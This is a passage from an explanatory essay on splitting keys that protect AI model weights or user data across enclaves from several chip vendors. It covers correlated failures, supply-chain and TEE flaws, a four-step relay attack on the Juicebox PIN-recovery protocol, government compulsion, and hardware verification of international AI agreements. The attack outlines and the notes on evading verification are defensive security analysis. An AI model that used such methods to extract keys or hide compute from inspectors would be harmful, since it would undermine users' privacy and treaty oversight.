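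Motherboards have common suppliers too. Ferreira (2026), in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, describes flaws that cut the time to guess a six-digit PIN for an encrypted PC from 19 years to 20 days. One of the flaws is in flash memory chips from Winbond, and affected PCs need new hardware. The flaws were reported in PCs rather than enclaves, but they show how a cheap component from an outside supplier can undo a protection that the processor seems to provide.

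A few specialist companies also write start-up firmware for both Intel and AMD motherboards. Enclaves are supposed to stay secure even if that firmware is malicious, so compromising a supplier wouldn't break them directly. But it would give an attacker part of the access that Mior and DDRop require.

Chipmakers sometimes start from the same code. The industry group that defines the TPM, a security chip that can provide a second attestation, publishes sample code that Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability* describes as a blueprint for manufacturers. Intel researchers found a flaw in this code in 2026, and AMD confirmed that the flaw affected its own TPM software. TechSpot reports that corrected code had been available for months before AMD published its notice. A TPM from another company provides a separate signature, but both companies' code may contain the same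 flaw.

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon all sign attestations with ECDSA. They use different keys, and in some cases different elliptic curves, but someone with a large quantum computer could eventually forge all their signatures. Requiring signatures from three vendors wouldn't stop such an attacker. A system would need signatures from different mathematical families, for example ECDSA and ML-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both.

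### What 27 programs revealed about diversity

Vendors that share no suppliers can still have related failures. Intel and AMD developed similar memory encryption because they were solving the same problem. Software engineers had studied this effect decades earlier.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

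Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But 1,255 inputs caused two or more programs to fail, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and two of those inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

If three of the programs vote on each answer, the vote fails when two of them fail, much as a 2-of-3 split key leaks when an attacker breaks two vendors. On average across all possible groups of three, voting made failures about 19 times less likely than using a single program. The programs' individual failure rates imply that voting would have made failures more than 600 times less likely if the programs had failed independently.

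Supporters of the technique, led by Algirdas Avižienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had worked under looser rules than a serious project would use and that the programs had been tested too little. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that diversity was useless. Their reply holds up well, because the experiment shows that separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures, though it doesn't measure how often professional chip designers make matching mistakes.

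Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered an explanation in 1985: some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. Because both fail only on hard inputs, they fail together on 0.1%, even though neither programmer copied the other.

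Protecting a terabyte of memory at full speed is a hard input in this sense. Shared mistakes are also more dangerous in chips than in the students' programs, because attackers look for them on purpose and can use one repeatedly. Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, so a shared mistake mattered only when chance exposed it.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if designers use different methods, and so find different inputs hard, their designs' failures could in theory coincide even less often than if they were independent. For a split key, this favours combining different kinds of hardware over adding brands of the same kind. A smart card like those in Myst keeps its secrets on the chip, where a device attached to server memory can't reach them. Smart cards have weaknesses of their own, but a key that required shares from an Intel enclave, an AMD enclave and a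 smart card would survive both TEE.fail and DDRop.

### Different flaws and quick patches

Most of the evidence still supports using several vendors. Mior and Skyfall did not affect Intel's chips, and the flaws Google found were in Intel's own software. An attacker who wants all the shares normally has to find several unrelated flaws and keep each one usable until they have the last share.

Patching makes it harder to exploit several vendors at once. If each of three vendors has an exploitable flaw for 30 days a year, at independent random times, all three are vulnerable at once for (30/365)³ of the time, or about five hours a year on average.

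Intel and AMD publish many of their security notices on the same day each month, so customers often have to patch both companies' chips at once. If all three vendors disclosed serious flaws on the same day and customers took 30 days to install the fixes, all three vendors' chips would have known, unpatched flaws for the same 30 days.

Patching also does little against someone who found a flaw before the vendor did. If Mior affects the oldest chips its discoverers suspect, AMD had been selling vulnerable processors for about five years before it listed a fix. An attacker who knew about the flaw could have waited for a way to attack another vendor's chips too, though regular resharing would have limited the value of any shares stolen in the meantime. Physical attacks like DDRop are the worst case because they exploit encryption that vendors can't patch.

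### If AI makes flaws cheap to find

AI systems can already find flaws in ordinary software cheaply. In August 2025, the American research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The best models have become much more capable since then.

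The same kind of search is possible on some enclave software, because Intel publishes source code for its TDX software and AMD has published source code for its SEV firmware. The companies' circuit designs remain secret, so the contest is weaker evidence about hardware flaws. The more than 200 flaws that Intel and AMD disclosed in November 2026 are consistent with faster discovery, but the total doesn't show how many AI found. Second-hand equipment and better circuit boards are enough to explain the falling price of physical attacks, so that isn't evidence about AI either.

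The effect on split keys is therefore an inference. If a key were split among three vendors and AI raised an attacker's chance of breaking each one from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance of breaking all three and leaking the key would rise 27-fold, from 0.001 to 0.027, assuming the breaks were independent.

A powerful new model could also make failures coincide without any shared flaw. Suppose there are three vendors, and in four years out of five an attacker can't break any of them, but in the fifth a new model gives the attacker a 0.5 chance against each. The average chance per vendor is still 0.1 a year. The average chance of breaking all three is 0.2 × 0.5³, or 0.025, which is 25 times the 0.001 expected if each vendor failed independently with a chance of 0.1. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect, with hard inputs in place of bad years.

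Vendors can use the same models and search private source code and circuit designs that attackers don't have. If they get a new model first, they may find and fix many flaws before anyone exploits them. This helps most with chips still in development and firmware that customers update quickly. It helps much less with chips already in data centres, where some flaws are permanent and a verifier using Intel's default settings may wait a year to learn that a machine lacks a fix. Easier discovery of flaws therefore threatens the defence based on quick patching more than the one based on different designs, and a developer who expects it should reshare more often and insist on early verification data.

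## Trust that remains in software, operators and governments

A key split among three chips can still be stolen if they all run the same faulty program, even if the chips have no suppliers, code or design choices in common. Suppose the program releases its share of the key whenever a request contains an unusually long account name. An attacker who discovers this can send the same request to an Intel, an AMD and an Amazon enclave and collect all three shares without breaking any hardware.

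### One program in every trust domain

If every domain runs the same program, as in Signal's SVR3, one bug can leak all the shares. Suppose the program has a 0.05 chance of containing such a bug, and each vendor's chips fail independently with probability 0.1. A 3-of-3 key then leaks with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051.

If three teams write separate programs, each with the same chance of a bug, each domain fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.145. All three fail with probability 0.145³, or about 0.003. Separate programs help a 2-of-3 key much less, lowering the risk only from 0.077 to 0.057, because the attacker can pick the two weakest domains.

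These figures probably overstate the benefit, since Knight and Leveson's students made related mistakes while working independently. Separate teams also work from the same specification. If it doesn't require a fresh random number in each attestation, all three programs will accept old attestations.

Reproducible builds stop a developer from publishing clean code and running something else, but they don't remove bugs from the published code. Public review can find a bug if a competent reviewer looks for it, but reviewers miss things. Verichains extracted keys from signing software that had passed several audits. Dauterman and colleagues say that protecting against a flaw in the shared code would require different implementations or formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

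Formal verification suits small programs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that Linux has millions of lines of code and more than 1,000 vulnerabilities discovered in recent years. Some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. A program that stores and releases key shares can be smaller still, so it is a much better candidate for formal verification than the software that runs a large model.

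Even a correct program can misbehave if the operator changes its settings. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites a security audit of WhatsApp's private AI system that stressed incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. If the measurement leaves out a setting that turns on logging, the operator can record every prompt while the chips still attest to the approved program.

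AI developers may also refuse to publish their code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes building and auditing secret code inside enclaves, which then certify its properties to outsiders. Anyone relying on such a certificate must trust the vendor of the auditing chip. Repeating the audit on other vendors' chips would make a false certificate harder to produce, but would also expose the secret code to more vendors.

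A malicious update has the same effect as a bug. Key holders could limit the damage by updating on different days, so that the first domain to run the bad code exposes only one share. This works only if somebody notices before the last domain updates.

### The software that splits the secret

In Signal's system, the app on the user's phone splits the secret and puts it back together. A malicious app could send the secret straight to an attacker, no matter how many vendors' hardware protects the shares.

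In *Flock*, a system for dividing secrets among clouds, Kaviani, Tan and colleagues (2024) assume that the app is open source, closely examined and uncompromised. They argue that servers are a more attractive target than the app because a server holds many users' data and can change its behaviour unseen. The assumption is reasonable for an installed app if everyone receives the same version. It is weaker for a web page because the browser downloads the code again on each visit, so the operator can send one user different code. Gloria Z suggests publishing every release in a public log to expose a version made for a single victim.

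The app also decides which servers to trust. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* (2025), describes a possible attack on Juicebox, a key recovery protocol similar to Signal's:

1. The attacker breaks into the service provider and directs the app to fake servers that use the real servers' identifiers.
2. The user enters the correct PIN. The app sends each fake server a tag that would normally prove this to the real one.
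3. The attacker forwards the tag to the real server, which resets its count of wrong guesses.
4. The attacker makes more guesses and sends the tag again whenever the count gets too high.

Both Green and the developers of Juicebox doubt that the attack would work in practice. The attack still shows why an app shouldn't accept a new list of servers from the operator without checking the servers' attestations against measurements and root certificates the app already has.

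### When one company runs every domain

X, formerly Twitter, uses Juicebox to back up the keys to its users' encrypted messages. In June 2025, Green warned that splitting keys among servers does little to protect users from X if X controls all the servers. An X engineer replied that some of the servers were hardware security modules. Nora Trapp, who designed Juicebox, examined the servers from outside and thought their response times suggested they were running in software.

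X's *cryptography primer* now describes splitting a key among three servers, all operated by X, two of them in hardware security modules. Any two shares recover the key, so every recovery involves at least one module. But X already controls the ordinary server, so it needs only one more share and could get it by breaking either module. The split therefore protects the key from X less well than a single module holding the whole key would. If X had an independent 0.1 chance of breaking each module, its chance of recovering the key would be 0.19 with the split and 0.1 with the single module.

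Running the servers through separate organisations avoids this problem but takes much more work. Dauterman and colleagues give examples in their survey of services that divide trust. For private statistics on COVID-19 exposure, the nonprofit ISRG ran one server and the US National Institutes of Health ran another. ISRG had to test and debug the system across organisations with no common release process. Meta measures the effect of advertisements through a joint computation with each advertiser, and at first took months to add a new advertiser.

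Other services were easier to set up because they divided control less completely. On some blockchains, many of the supposedly separate nodes run on servers rented from one hosting company. Several cryptocurrency custody firms split customers' signing keys among hardware modules, but each firm installs all of its own modules, and customers can't check the installation. A firm can lock itself out after installation to protect against later break-ins, but then it can't fix bugs.

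If a single organisation spreads the shares across ordinary virtual machines in several clouds, anyone who steals its administrator passwords gets every share. Using different TEEs, as Signal does, is meant to keep the administrator out too. Kaviani and colleagues object that an application provider that controls its servers could exploit leaks in the enclaves.

The objection is strongest for Intel SGX, where the tenant controls the operating system around the enclave. With AMD SEV-SNP, the enclave is the whole virtual machine, and many attacks require control of the hypervisor, which the cloud provider runs. To carry out those attacks, the tenant would need the provider's help or another flaw to exploit.

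### Letting each user set up the domains

Kaviani and colleagues propose that the user's app should rent the servers, an arrangement they call on-demand distributed trust. In Flock, the app works as follows:

1. It fills in the registration forms for accounts with several cloud companies. The user only has to complete steps such as entering codes sent by text message.
2. It installs a small program in each account. The service provider runs one more party on its own server.
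3. It splits the user's secret and gives each party a share.
4. When the user needs the secret, the app starts the programs. The clouds charge for computing only while the programs run.
5. The programs communicate through a relay run by the provider. They encrypt their messages, so the relay learns only the messages' lengths.

The provider pays the cloud bills, and Kaviani and colleagues suspect that it could use this to persuade a cloud's support staff to grant it access to the accounts. They suggest giving users virtual payment cards with spending limits instead.

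Flock took 5% longer on average than an ordinary distributed system. It cost 2.27 times as much when the ordinary system's servers were fully busy and 23% more at half load, but less below about a fifth of capacity. These figures exclude the cost of finding and paying partner organisations, which Flock avoids.

| Who runs the domains | Who could collect every share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
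| One organisation, with ordinary machines in several clouds | The organisation, or a thief with its passwords | None beyond renting servers |
| One organisation, with different TEEs in several clouds | An attacker who breaks enough TEEs or gets malicious code accepted | Checking the code and each TEE |
| Separate organisations | Enough of the organisations acting together | Joint testing and long negotiations |
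| Each user, through personal cloud accounts | Whoever controls the user's app | Works only with that user's data or public data |

Flock suits a key that protects one person's conversations with an AI assistant. It suits a model's weights less well, because the developer owns them and would control all the cloud accounts. It is also far too slow to run a model. Decrypting just 1,024 bits under MPC sent about 60 megabytes of data. Flock doesn't support training a model on many users' private data either.

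### Who can open the server

An operator who can open a server can attach a device like those used in TEE.fail and DDRop, so security depends on where the server is housed as well as which chip it uses. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host with no reason to attack either the developer or the user, and describes cloud providers as natural candidates. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests that an outside body could certify the location, with sensors to detect anyone opening the machines.

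A customer who relies on *Proof of Cloud* to check the hardware's location must trust the infrastructure provider as well as the chipmaker. That provider may not be neutral when the secret is a valuable model, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop AI and could benefit from a competitor's weights.

Spreading key holders across three clouds also divides physical custody. If three vendors' chips are in one building, one technician could reach all of them. But MPC runs much faster when the machines are close together, so spreading them out slows it down. Keeping them in separate locked rooms with guards from different organisations would help, but it would be expensive.

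### Several vendors under one government

Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American companies. If the United States government could compel each of them to help, splitting a key among them would offer little protection against it. The government would still have to involve more people in more companies, which would make an order harder to keep secret. Compelling the operator may be easier. Green notes that a warrant or subpoena could make X recover a user's key.

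A developer worried about governments should count key shares by country as well as by vendor. Suppose two key holders use American chips, two use Chinese chips, and any three shares recover the key. Neither government can get the key from its own companies alone, and the service keeps running if one chip is lost. But either government can stop the service by ordering both its companies to withdraw.

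Adding two chips from a third country, while still requiring three shares, removes that veto. Any two of the governments could then recover the key together. The location of the servers also matters, because American technicians can physically access a Chinese chip in an American data centre. A committee like TeeDAO's would need chips from at least four countries, for the same reason it needs four vendors.

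It is easier to find suitable chips for guarding keys than for running models. NXP of the Netherlands, Infineon of Germany and Samsung of South Korea all make smart cards. Leading AI chips depend on a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

### Checking an AI agreement with a rival's chips

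Governments may one day agree to limit or test powerful AI models and want proof that the others are complying. Baker and colleagues describe how AI chips could sign certificates recording which model, data and code they used. An inspector could check the certificates without seeing the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip to verify or enforce rules. A group of states could jointly control changes to those rules, and a split signing key would be a natural way to enforce this.

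The government under inspection wants the chip to keep its models secret, while the inspecting government wants certificates that nobody can fake. Chinese inspectors relying on American chips in an American data centre would have to worry that the US government could order the vendor to sign false certificates. If American inspectors relied on American chips in China, the Chinese government would worry about its models leaking. Gloria Z concludes that depending only on vendors based in one country is probably unacceptable.

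Baker and colleagues list further objections:

- **Physical control:** The government under inspection may control the building and be able to attack the chips.
- **Past failures:** By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features in 2024.
- **Replacement costs:** Replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100s with an unpatchable flaw, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

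A genuine certificate can also cover only part of what a data centre is doing. Gloria Z points out that the operator can start a second virtual machine that doesn't report to anyone. If a centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1% of its capacity is 10¹⁷ operations per second. Hidden work running at that rate would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in one proposed treaty, in about 116 days. Adding another vendor's signature wouldn't expose this work. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as power use or network traffic.

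Running a test on both countries' chips would make the result harder to fake but expose the model to both. To avoid this trade-off, Baker and colleagues propose a small, jointly secured data centre. The inspecting government supplies and operates the chips, so it can trust the results. The other government controls the surrounding room, searches people as they leave, blocks radio signals and limits the data that goes out. A leaky chip does less harm there because the secret can't easily leave the room. The arrangement still depends on the guards, whom an adversary might bribe.

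*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme that combines simple monitoring devices with a jointly verified data centre, and considers it possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that it is unclear how well today's TEEs would resist determined attackers and that new AI chips might be needed.

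Politics may be as large an obstacle as engineering. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published an assessment that binding agreements "with real teeth" between the United States and China are probably impossible for now. Researchers from both countries are still working on how such agreements could be possible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent example.

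### Making one chip inspectable

A developer can try to make a single chip trustworthy by checking how it was designed and built, instead of adding vendors. *ZTEE*, an essay from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, divides this task into four parts.

The chip should generate its own signing key from electrical noise, preferably after leaving the factory, so that the factory can't keep a copy. It could also derive a second key from tiny, random manufacturing differences. Ideally, tampering with the chip would destroy this second key.

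**Publishing the design.** Inspectors need a trustworthy blueprint to compare with the finished chip. Projects such as OpenTitan publish much of their designs, but factories' confidentiality agreements prevent them from releasing the final layout. Flashbots found open manufacturing specifications only for older processes, the most advanced of which is 130 nanometres. The most advanced factories are at about 2 nanometres. A chip made at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much and have 5 to 10 times worse power use or speed.

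**Examining the chip.** An inspector can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it with an electron microscope, which can reveal very subtle changes but destroys the chip. Infrared light passes through silicon, so infrared imaging leaves the chip usable, but the picture is much coarser. It might reveal a backdoor triggered by a particular 64-bit number, since just checking for that number takes more than 400 transistors, but it could miss smaller changes.

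**Choosing samples and inspectors.** If 1% of a large batch contains a backdoor, destructively inspecting 300 random chips finds at least one bad chip with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one chip in 10,000 is bad, the same sample finds one about 3% of the time. Flashbots therefore also proposes assigning chips to buyers at random, so that a manufacturer can't send a bad one to a chosen victim. Inspectors are also chosen at random and publish signed reports.

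Infrared inspection conflicts with physical security because it needs the back of the chip exposed, which rules out common protective coatings. If someone adds a coating after the inspection, the next inspector can check the coating but not the chip underneath.

| Method | What it helps prevent | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from several vendors | One vendor exposing the key | Enough vendors don't fail together |
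| Key generated on the chip | The factory keeping a copy | The generator is unpredictable and the key can't be extracted |
| Open design | Hidden functions in the blueprint | Reviewers find them, and the chip matches the blueprint |
| Destructive sampling | Widespread changes during manufacturing | The sample is random and the inspectors are honest |
| Infrared inspection | Large changes in the actual chip used | Harmful changes are large enough to see |

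The methods work well together. In the earlier example where Intel and AMD could fail together, a 3-of-3 key leaked with probability 0.003. If inspection lowered the third vendor's chance of failing from 0.1 to 0.02, the probability of a leak would fall to 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1² × 0.02, or about 0.0006. The inspected chip could be slow and old-fashioned, because releasing a key takes very little computing power.

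Inspection, unlike adding vendors, could let rival governments rely on the same chip without exposing the secret to hardware that only one side trusts. Both sides would agree on one simple design, and each would choose its own random sample to take apart. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security component and stripping different copies down to different layers at the same time, which would make inspection faster but more expensive.

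A modern accelerator is much harder to inspect than a chip that only guards a model's key, because it has billions of transistors and requires advanced manufacturing processes whose details remain secret. For now, governments could more realistically build an inspectable chip to guard the key than one to run the model.
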